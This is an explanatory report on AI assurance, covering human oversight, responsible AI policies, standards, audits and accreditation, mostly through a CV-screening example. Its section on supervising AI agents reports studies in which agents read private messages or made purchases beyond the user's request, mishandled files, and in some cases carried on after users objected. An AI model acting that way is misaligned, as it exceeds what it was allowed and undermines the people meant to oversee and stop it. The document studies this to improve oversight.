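# AI assurance in organisations: human oversight, responsible AI policies, international standards and independent audit as grounds for trust

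## What is AI assurance, and how can it justify trust?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, is trustworthy. The idea comes from accountancy, where an outside accountant examines a company's books so that investors who never see them can rely on the published figures. Cyber security and quality management later adopted it. The British government applied it to AI, notably in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a government unit for data and AI policy, and in *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024).

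An assurance mechanism is an arrangement that gives outsiders a reason to believe a claim about an AI system. Organisations mainly use four: human oversight, responsible AI policies, international standards and third-party audit. For example, a retailer that receives thousands of job applications a month might buy a tool that scores CVs, so that its recruiters interview only the top scorers. The software company that developed the tool is the provider, and the retailer that uses it is the deployer. Both claim that the tool finds suitable people and does not discriminate, but the applicants have no way to check this.

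### Four mechanisms and one hiring tool

Human oversight means that a person can check, correct or stop the system. At the retailer, a recruiter might read a sample of the rejected CVs, with the power to overrule the score. In an example from the UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), a supplier's bias test shows that a CV screener may disadvantage disabled applicants, so the employer takes anyone who declares a disability out of automated scoring and has staff review those applications by hand. Oversight can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, for example when a recruiter has two hundred scores to approve in a morning.

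A responsible AI policy is a set of rules that an organisation writes for itself. The retailer's policy might name the manager responsible for the tool, tell staff where to take a concern, and commit the retailer to telling applicants when software has scored them. The UK government recommends all three measures to employers. However, having a policy does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. When an organisation adopts a policy or certificate for show and everyday practice stays the same, this is called symbolic adoption.

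International standards are agreed ways of doing things that experts from industry, universities and elsewhere negotiate through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Some cover the tool itself, such as ISO/IEC TR 24027, which deals with bias in AI systems and how to measure it. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers an organisation's management system, meaning its documented policies, roles and processes for pursuing an aim, rather than its products. A provider can therefore run an orderly management system and still sell a poor CV screener, which is easy to overlook when reading a sales page.

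An audit is a structured examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of both the system's provider and its deployer. The UK government gives the example of a company that screens job candidates with its own AI system. An outside auditor agrees the scope with staff, obtains data and access to the system, measures which candidates get through, and finds that the model favours those from a certain area. Addresses can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, so a model that never sees an applicant's ethnicity can still discriminate by ethnicity. The auditor then helps the developers fix the problem, which is useful to the company but gives the auditor a stake in the repaired system. Independent validation is particularly necessary in hiring, according to CDEI's *Helping recruiters to innovate responsibly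 with data-driven tools* (2021), because unfair tools can significantly harm individuals.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that people have towards a system, and a system is trustworthy if it deserves that attitude. Either can exist without the other. In CDEI's terms, the retailer's trust is misplaced if it relies on a tool that rejects good candidates. Its mistrust is unjustified if it refuses a tool that would have treated applicants more fairly than its own recruiters do, and it then loses the benefit of a good system. Justified trust requires both a trustworthy system and people who trust it.

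Assurance should therefore aim for calibrated trust, which matches how trustworthy a system actually is, rather than simply for more trust. A certificate that persuades a retailer to buy a discriminatory hiring tool makes matters worse. Calibrated trust also comes in degrees, so a retailer might reasonably use a tool to rank applicants for warehouse work but not to judge people with long career gaps.

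Several groups need this calibration for different reasons. The retailer, as a customer, wants to know whether the tool works and is lawful to use. Its recruiters have to act on the scores. Investors in the provider want to know whether a discrimination scandal is coming, insurers want to know how to price that risk, and regulators want evidence that the company is obeying the law. The applicants have the most at stake and the least say, since they did not choose the tool and often cannot avoid it. CDEI's *Enabling trustworthy innovation by assuring AI systems* (2021) describes assurance passing down the supply chain, from developer to buyer and from buyer to people such as a job applicant whose CV an AI tool sifts. In *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, holds that justified trust must reach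 governments and affected communities as well as buyers. That standard is demanding because the provider or the retailer usually commissions the assurance, and a technical report that satisfies an insurer's analyst will mean little to a rejected applicant.

Each of these people may find it hard to look into the matter for themselves. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, quoted in the online guide *Assurance ecosystem*, argues that a society in which people can place trust needs ways for them to check one another's claims, but that "active checking of information is pretty hard for many of us".

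### Why good and bad systems look alike

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives economists' standard account of what happens when buyers cannot check quality. Its example is used cars, "lemon" being American slang for a bad one. Suppose the quality of cars, x, ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, but only the owner knows x. At a price p, owners offer only the cars that are worth p or less to them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. If the price falls, owners withdraw the best of the remaining cars, and the average car is again worth less to a buyer than the new price. No car sells at any price, even though every sale would have left both sides better off.

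Real markets seldom collapse so completely, but the same mechanism applies to hiring tools. A provider that spends a year testing its screener on different groups of applicants makes the same claims on its website as a provider that tested nothing. If the retailer cannot tell them apart, it will pay both the same, and the careful provider will get no return on its spending. Akerlof adds that where buyers judge by the average, the rewards of good quality go mostly to sellers as a group, so each seller has a reason to lower its own quality. Erlei, Cau and colleagues built an experimental market for AI systems on this model in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), and found that even partial information about quality helped people avoid the bad systems.

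The retailer is worse off than the car buyer in two respects. First, the owner of a lemon knows it is a lemon, but a provider that has never compared rejection rates between ethnic groups does not know whether its tool discriminates. CDEI accordingly separates an information problem (finding out whether the system is trustworthy) from a communication problem (getting the evidence to those who need it, in terms they can follow). Akerlof's sellers face only the communication problem. Second, the car buyer discovers the car's quality after a few months on the road, while the retailer never sees how the people it rejected would have done the job.

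Akerlof lists several remedies that markets have developed: guarantees, which shift the risk to the seller; brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by shopping elsewhere; and licences and certificates, which attest to a level of skill. Brands do little for the rejected applicant, who was never the provider's customer. Publishing everything would not fully solve the problem either. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the safety-relevant details about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Outsiders therefore need some visible sign in place of the details they cannot see.

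### When a signal tells outsiders anything

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when such a sign carries information. In the model, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Employers cannot see a worker's productivity, but they can see education. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with education of at least y\* and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y\* raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers will not get that much education if y\* > 1, because it would cost them more than they gain. The more productive workers will if y\*/2 < 1, or y\* < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

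The general condition for separating good from bad is:

cost to the good type < benefit of the signal < cost to the bad type

Suppose a certificate would bring the provider of a hiring tool £100,000 in extra business. A careful provider can earn it for £40,000, but a careless one would have to spend £150,000 because it must first rebuild its tool. Only the careful provider applies, so the retailer can trust that a certified provider is careful. If the careless provider could pass by spending £60,000 on paperwork, both would apply and the certificate wouldn't help the retailer tell them apart.

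In Spence's model, a signal that costs both types of worker the same can never be informative. Raising the education threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts the workers no better and only costs the productive ones more, so making a certification scheme more burdensome does not by itself make it more credible. In some stable outcomes, everyone acquires the credential because employers insist on it, and it distinguishes nobody. The same may be true of a certificate that every provider holds because every tender requires one. Education does not make anyone more productive in Spence's example, whereas preparing for an audit might well improve a hiring tool. A mechanism can improve systems without showing outsiders which ones are good, or show which ones are good without improving them.

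Spence's simplest case sorts people without error, which no audit does. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the value of an imperfect one. Call a system sound if it does what its provider claims, and suppose that 60% of hiring tools are sound and that a sound tool passes the audit 95% of the time. Then:

P(sound | pass) = (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × r)

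where r is the share of unsound tools that pass. Here is the result for 1,000 tools, with a lax audit (r = 80%) and a strict one (r = 10%).

| | Lax audit | Strict audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tools that pass, out of 600 | 570 | 570 |
| Unsound tools that pass, out of 400 | 320 | 40 |
| Chance that a tool that passed is sound | 64% | 93% |
| Chance that a tool that failed is sound | 27% | 8% |

A pass in the lax audit raises the retailer's confidence from 60% to 64%, which is hardly worth the fee. A pass in the strict audit raises it to 93%. Both audits pass good tools at the same rate, so the difference comes entirely from how often they pass bad ones. Auditors have little commercial reason to publish that figure. The confidence a pass justifies also depends on how many tools on the market are sound. If only 20% were sound, a pass in the strict audit would justify about 70% confidence.

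The same figures show how an audit can fail Spence's condition. Suppose a provider can secretly try again after each failure, with the same auditor or another, and each attempt is an independent draw. A sound tool needs on average 1.05 attempts to pass. An unsound tool needs 1.25 in the lax audit and 10 in the strict one. Under the lax audit, almost any certificate worth pursuing for a good provider is also worth pursuing for a bad one. The strict audit deters careless providers only while the certificate is worth less than ten audit fees. Above that, they can profitably keep trying until they pass, and retailers who see only the successes are back at 60%. This is one reason to take seriously the call by Brundage and colleagues for standard terms that stop companies shopping around for a favourable auditor.

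### How cheaply could a careless organisation imitate each one?

A responsible AI policy is the easiest form of assurance to copy. A careless retailer can adapt another company's principles in an afternoon, about as easily as a careful one can, so the policy cannot work as a signal in Spence's sense, which must be harder for the careless company to send. A policy meets that condition only when it contains promises that outsiders can test and hold the company to, such as a published rejection rate for each group of applicants.

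Human oversight is nearly as cheap to imitate. The retailer can assign a recruiter to click "approve" and then truthfully state that a person makes every decision. Real oversight costs more because the recruiter needs time, training and authority to disagree, and applicants cannot see whether the recruiter has them. Records of how often recruiters overruled the tool, and what happened afterwards, would be harder to fake, though a determined company could fake those too.

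Getting certified against a management standard takes money and staff time, so a certificate at least screens out companies that will not make an effort. But much of that effort goes into writing documents, which a careless company can also do. The ease of certification may also depend more on a company's size than on its quality, since a large, careless provider with a compliance department could find it easier than a careful provider with twelve employees. The certificate is informative to the extent that auditors compare the documents with what staff do.

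Third-party audits vary the most in how hard they are to fool. An auditor who tests the CV screener on data they choose, with access to the system and freedom to publish, is much harder to fool than one who reads the provider's summary of its own tests. Usually the organisation under audit chooses and pays its auditor (the auditee-pays model), which gives the auditor a commercial reason to be lenient.

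### From standard to accreditation

The value of a check depends heavily on who does it. In first-party assessment, an organisation assesses itself, as when the provider tests its own screener. In second-party assessment, the customer assesses the system, as when the retailer runs the tool on last year's applications before buying. In third-party assessment, a body independent of both does so. Self-assessment is useful because the provider knows the system best and can test it earliest, but outsiders have good reason to discount a company's assessment of its own work. A customer's test is more credible, at least to that customer. But it protects the customer's interests, which may differ from those of the applicants.

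CDEI adopts accountants' five elements of a proper assurance engagement. The first is the involvement of three parties: one responsible for the subject matter (here the provider), a practitioner who examines it (the auditor) and a user who relies on the result (the retailer, or an applicant). The second is an agreed subject matter, such as the screener's pass rates by sex and ethnicity. The third is suitable criteria, such as a maximum gap between groups. The fourth is enough evidence of adequate quality, and the fifth is the auditor's conclusion. The criteria deserve the most suspicion, because a favourable choice can make almost any tool look good. In one of the UK government's hiring examples, a supplier of interview-transcription software advertises 97% accuracy for native English speakers. The buyer learns that accuracy is 95% on recordings that include non-native speakers, but still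 accepts the tool because its benchmark for human transcribers is 90%.

Standards supply criteria that the company did not write itself. As the UK government puts it, "Without standards we have advice, not assurance". Conformity assessment is the broad term for checking against them. It shows whether a product or system meets specified requirements, often those of a law. Certification is the formal statement that can follow. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) was the world association for this work, and its *What is certification?* (2021) gives the official definition, a "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". This definition is broad enough to mislead buyers, since certificates for an auditor's training, a company's management system and a hiring tool cover different things. The body that writes the standard does not issue the certificate. ISO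 performs no certification, so a company with an "ISO certificate" holds one from a separate certification body that audited it.

Two certificates against the same standard may rest on very different amounts of work. The level of assurance is how much confidence an audit's conclusion justifies, given the evidence and access behind it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for frontier developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out any material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues put the best practice of early 2026 at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. An audit can also go out of date. If the provider updates its screener in March, a January audit describes a tool that the retailer no longer uses. In *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust?*, Pratt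 reports that AI assurers said most of their work takes place before deployment, and that monitoring afterwards is the service clients request least.

Akerlof's problem also applies to certifiers. The retailer cannot see whether a tool is sound, so it looks for a certificate, but it cannot see whether the certifier is strict or lax. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* argues that even a rigorous evaluation may persuade nobody without confidence in the assurer's competence and impartiality. The established answer is accreditation, the formal recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) grants it. The Global Accreditation Cooperation sits above the national bodies and took over the IAF's role when the IAF closed on 1 January 2026.

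The retailer's trust then depends on the standard, the audit, the certificate and the accreditor who checks the certifier. That last check can be missing, because accreditation is often optional. ISO's *How to become a certification body* advises that a certification body may decide whether to seek it. An unaccredited certifier may do excellent work, but the retailer has only the certifier's word for that. Accreditation is also new for AI. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), UKAS was still piloting accreditation for certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2025, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance.

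## What does human oversight involve, and does it catch errors?

Human oversight can be close or distant. In the closest form, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. The retailer's recruiter, for example, opens every CV the tool marks for rejection and confirms or overturns the score. In a more distant form, the system acts alone while someone monitors it and can intervene. The recruiter might watch a chart of rejection rates and suspend the tool if the rate for one group jumps. In the most distant form, managers govern the system as a whole, deciding whether to use the tool at all, for which jobs and with what pass mark, and when to withdraw it.

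These forms of oversight address different problems. Approval can correct a single bad decision, but it takes the most labour. Monitoring shows patterns that nobody could see in one CV, though usually after some applicants have lost out. Governance can change or remove the tool, but it does little for the individual whom a generally good tool misjudges.

A human overseer needs information, competence, time, authority and an incentive to disagree. A recruiter who checks an AI tool's scores for job candidates, for example, has to see the CV as well as the score, and know what the score leaves out. They need enough experience of hiring to recognise a good candidate whom the tool has marked down, and enough time to read the CV. They must be able to overturn the score without a manager's approval. They also need a reason to disagree, and they have none if a bad hire counts against them but nobody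 notices when they reject a good candidate.

### What European law requires

European law deals with human oversight in two main places. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, governs how companies design "high-risk" systems, a category that covers areas such as employment. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives a right to the person affected by a decision.

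Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
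- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt from this rule where it would be disproportionate under the law. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed a new timetable for the high-risk rules as a whole, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

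Article 14 gives overseers information and the power to reject a tool's output. It does not set a minimum time per case or specify how many errors an overseer must catch, and it does not cover how an employer treats a recruiter who keeps disagreeing with the tool.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what the right covers.

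Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement takes a decision outside the article, a company can avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". European and British data protection authorities have issued guidance that a token gesture or rubber stamp does not count, but the guidance does not settle how much involvement is enough.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) partly answered this question in the SCHUFA case (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023). A lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a negative score. She asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

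The Court disagreed with this division of labour. It held that a score can itself be a "decision" when a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because only the lender would have a duty to explain the score and only the agency would have the information to do so.

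By the same reasoning, a hiring tool may fall under Article 22 if the recruiter using it rejects nearly everyone with a low score. It is less certain how far this reasoning extends, because the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks behaved, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The Court also set no percentage for how often decisions must follow the score. A retailer that wants to show its recruiters really decide would therefore benefit from recording how often they depart from the score.

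The European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft compromise among member states left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

### How people handle algorithmic advice

Laws that require human oversight assume that a person reviewing an algorithm's output can tell when it is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) tested that assumption against the research. Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven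 defines "meaningful" precisely. Together they suggest that reviewers should have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information independently. These components do not include time or incentives.

Green concludes that the vast majority of the evidence shows people cannot reliably do what oversight policies expect of them. One reason is automation bias, which leads people to fail to act because the system gave no alert (errors of omission) and to follow bad advice despite evidence against it (errors of commission). For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

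American judges erred in the other direction, frequently overriding algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Urging overseers to disagree more often might have helped in London but done harm in these courts. Oversight does sometimes catch errors, and child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's mistakes.

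*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes an experiment much closer to the retailer's case, run by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to from twelve pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and a game about repaying money, so the researchers knew how each had performed. Some professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who had advice which AI it came from, and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

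The professionals followed the generic, discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women instead. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The AI's influence was fairly weak, but it was still enough to carry the AI's bias into the results.

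The incentives may explain some of this. The professionals earned more if the person they chose performed well, but nothing extra for being fair, and most would have earned more by following either AI completely. In follow-up interviews, participants said they represented their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Real recruiters have legal duties that the experiment did not include, but they probably feel similar pressures.

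Combining recruiters' experience with AI could reduce bias in hiring, according to Kaya and Bogers (2026), but few researchers have compared how fair human, AI and combined decisions are. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a rare example, the result depended on both the professionals' own preferences and the tool's bias.

### When adding a person makes results worse

Whether adding a person to an AI system improves results depends largely on which would do better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, combinations did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining them brought gains when people were better than the AI and losses when the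 AI was better.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, they found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and results varied a great deal between experiments. The tasks also included writing and other creative work, so the averages are only indirect evidence about oversight, but they suggest that adding a person to a system that already outperforms people will often make it less accurate.

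Human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose the hiring tool makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 (2%) are wrong and 9,800 are correct. A reviewer checks them all, catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions. The reviewer therefore corrects 80 errors, misses 120 and adds 98 new ones. That leaves 218 wrong decisions, 18 more than without the review.

Write e for the tool's error rate, c for the share of errors the reviewer catches and w for the share of correct decisions they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

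e × c > (1 − e) × w

At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer reduces errors overall only if c, the share of wrong decisions they correct, is more than 49 times w, the share of right decisions they overturn. They must rarely overturn right decisions, because there are 49 of them for every wrong one. The same reviewer would clearly help with a worse tool. If 10% of its decisions were wrong, they would correct 400 errors and add 90.

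The time a reviewer spends on each case affects both rates. The table compares the original reviewer, assumed to spend three minutes per case, with a hurried reviewer and a careful one. The rates are assumptions chosen to illustrate the effect.

| | No review | 1 minute each | 3 minutes each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 0% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Share of correct decisions overturned | 0% | 1.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
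| Errors caught | 0 | 40 | 80 | 140 |
| Errors missed | 200 | 160 | 120 | 60 |
| Errors added | 0 | 147 | 98 | 49 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 200 | 307 | 218 | 109 |
| Hours of work | 0 | 167 | 500 | 1,667 |

Here only the careful reviewer makes fewer errors than the tool alone, and the reviewing takes roughly a year of one employee's full-time work. But counting errors treats them all as equally bad. The retailer might reasonably prefer to have a reviewer who corrects 80 decisions and adds 98 new errors if each of the 80 would have wrongly shut out a disabled applicant and each of the 98 means one unnecessary interview.

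### Supervising agents that keep asking for approval

Oversight becomes harder with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as sending emails, buying tickets or editing files. Many ask the user's permission before acting, and a long task can produce hundreds of requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also points to anchoring, people's tendency to agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

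Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The participants who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%. They spent about 142 seconds on the 18 actions, or roughly eight seconds each. They also refused about 6% of the actions that the task required.

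One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed and many people would welcome. Without that call, the share let through falls to 32%.

Letting people set rules in advance did not help. Yan's participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved more of the overreach than the people who decided everything case by case. Yan recruited extra people into this group after the initial random assignment, so this comparison is a little weaker than the others. Participants reported feeling in control under every arrangement, including the one that protected them least.

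People who know the subject catch more errors, but they still miss many. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervise a coding agent. In some tasks the researchers planted a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%, which happens to be close to the 40% in the worked example. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. In 79% of the misses, participants rated themselves confident that their solution met the requirements.

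Participants again spent longer where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes on average) than where they missed it (5.8 minutes). Some of that difference must be time spent repairing the defect after catching it, so doubling the time allowed would not necessarily double the catch rate.

Better displays have not solved the problem so far. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record a web-browsing agent shows its user so that it set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with twelve people, users found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed one. The sample was small, but people in the coding experiment were also highly confident when they missed errors.

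Some users respond by switching on automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a technical command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed choice.

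The alternative is to watch the agent and step in when necessary. Experienced users seem to move towards this by themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic which suggest that these users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Interrupting works only if there is time to do it and the agent obeys. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 agent failures. In 60, people had no real opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. In another 42, they tried to stop the agent or take over and failed, and in 25 of those the agent carried on, or went further, after the user objected. These counts come from a collection of failures, so they do not measure how often agents ignore people in ordinary use.

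### Does the overseer mainly absorb the blame?

On a harsher interpretation, organisations do not really need the overseer to catch errors. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The operator protects the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

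Green's review lends this some support. All ten documents it covers on contested American risk-assessment tools stress that a human has discretion. The developer of COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, acknowledged that the tool makes mistakes and wrote that staff should override it where appropriate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of COMPAS in sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give it. In both cases, human oversight helped to justify a tool with known faults. Green argues that such oversight policies let vendors and agencies shift responsibility onto front-line staff.

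Overseers stopped about 60% of the overreach in Yan's experiment and fixed 39% of the silent defects in Dissanayake's, so they are not only there for show. Nor does the law always let responsibility shift to them. SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions, but the Court treated the agency's own scoring as a decision. The objection that overseers are there for show is strongest where they lack the means to do the job. A company that gives a recruiter eight seconds per case and then disciplines them for missing an error has made the recruiter a crumple zone for blame, whatever it intended.

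Defenders of oversight reply that these are design faults that organisations can correct. One remedy is selective review. In the worked example, three minutes on every case took 500 hours and left 218 wrong decisions. The same 500 hours would allow ten minutes on each of 3,000 cases. If the retailer could pick 3,000 that contained 70% of the errors, the careful reviewer would catch 98 and introduce about 14 new ones, leaving 116 wrong decisions. Even 3,000 cases picked at random would leave about 173, because a few careful checks introduce fewer errors than many hasty ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and similarly finds that, beyond some point, sending them more cases makes the system less safe.

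The experimental support is weaker. In another arm of Yan's experiment, an AI model approved eight harmless actions itself and passed ten to people, including all seven that went too far. People had about twelve seconds per request instead of eight, but they still approved 46% of the actions that went too far, no better than the 40% approved by people who reviewed every request. Cutting the number of requests saved effort but didn't make people more discerning. What the remaining requests contain may matter more. The Singapore Consensus recommends going beyond a yes or no, for example by letting people review a plan before the agent starts, change a proposed action, and see which actions are irreversible.

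Seeded test errors are more promising. The organisation adds cases whose right answer it already knows, such as invented CVs of clearly qualified applicants who have been given low scores, and counts how many the reviewer corrects. There is no conclusive proof that this improves vigilance, but Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants' success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had done. Practice may account for part of the rise, since every participant received the feedback.

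The effect of a visible failure may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, a retailer would need to plant errors often, but it would gain a measured catch rate, which few organisations have and which it could show to an auditor.

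Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A recruiter who overturns 1% of scores may be approving a bad tool's scores without checking them, or may be right to trust a good tool. A high override rate can also mislead. In the worked example, 98 of the 178 decisions the reviewer overturned were correct. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call for oversight of the overrides themselves, to detect whether reviewers are introducing their own biases. For the retailer, this would mean comparing overrides by applicants' sex and ethnicity, and following up what happened to applicants whom the tool rejected but recruiters put through.

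Unlike the other remedies, a right of appeal draws on the knowledge of the person affected. A rejected applicant can explain that a two-year gap in their CV was due to illness, which a reviewer couldn't learn from the score. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know they can appeal or can't manage the effort. The process can be slow, and the job may be gone by the time it ends. The person who hears the appeal is also as fallible as any other reviewer. Appeals can therefore correct some individual errors, but the number of appeals doesn't reliably show how many errors there were.

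Green proposes shifting the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit the justification for public review and approval. Without that evidence, the agency could not use the algorithm.

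## What do responsible AI policies contain, and do organisations follow them?

A responsible AI policy can require an organisation to justify its AI systems before adopting them. Green wants the law to require the same of government agencies. Policies usually open with principles such as fairness, privacy and accountability. These are too general to settle whether a retailer should buy a particular CV screener, so the rest of the policy turns them into rules and duties.

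A responsible AI policy states which systems and staff it covers and which uses it prohibits, whatever their benefits. An inventory lists every system in use so that managers know what they have to oversee. Risk tiers let the organisation spend more effort on a CV screener than on a spelling checker. For riskier systems, the team proposing the system must write an impact assessment that explains whom it could harm and how the team will prevent that harm, and someone with the power to refuse must sign it off. Staff are trained in the rules and report problems through an incident procedure. A named person is accountable for each system, and the board reviews how well these arrangements are working. Auditors who certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 look for many of the same things.

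### A CV screener in an Australian government department

The Australian government publishes the rules for its own use of AI in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025). The current version took effect on 15 December 2025 and applies to federal departments and agencies, with some exceptions. Suppose a department wants to buy the retailer's CV screener.

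The team first decides whether the policy covers the tool. Incidental uses, such as a grammar checker built into office software, fall outside it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Basic information*, a guide to the first step of the assessment, lists recruitment among the areas that need careful thought. Tools in those areas are not automatically high-risk, but the team would almost certainly find that the policy covers this one, and it must record why.

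The screener then needs an owner. According to the APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants, every system in scope has a designated "use case owner". A senior "accountable official" keeps a register of these owners, and the department shares its register of systems with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months.

The team must then complete an impact assessment during the design phase, while the system is still easy to change. The Australian Government's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) has teams assess a system against the country's AI ethics principles. The team rates the inherent risk, before any safeguards, and then the residual risk, with safeguards in place. The screener might get a high inherent rating because it could shut out disabled applicants, and a lower residual rating if staff review those applications by hand.

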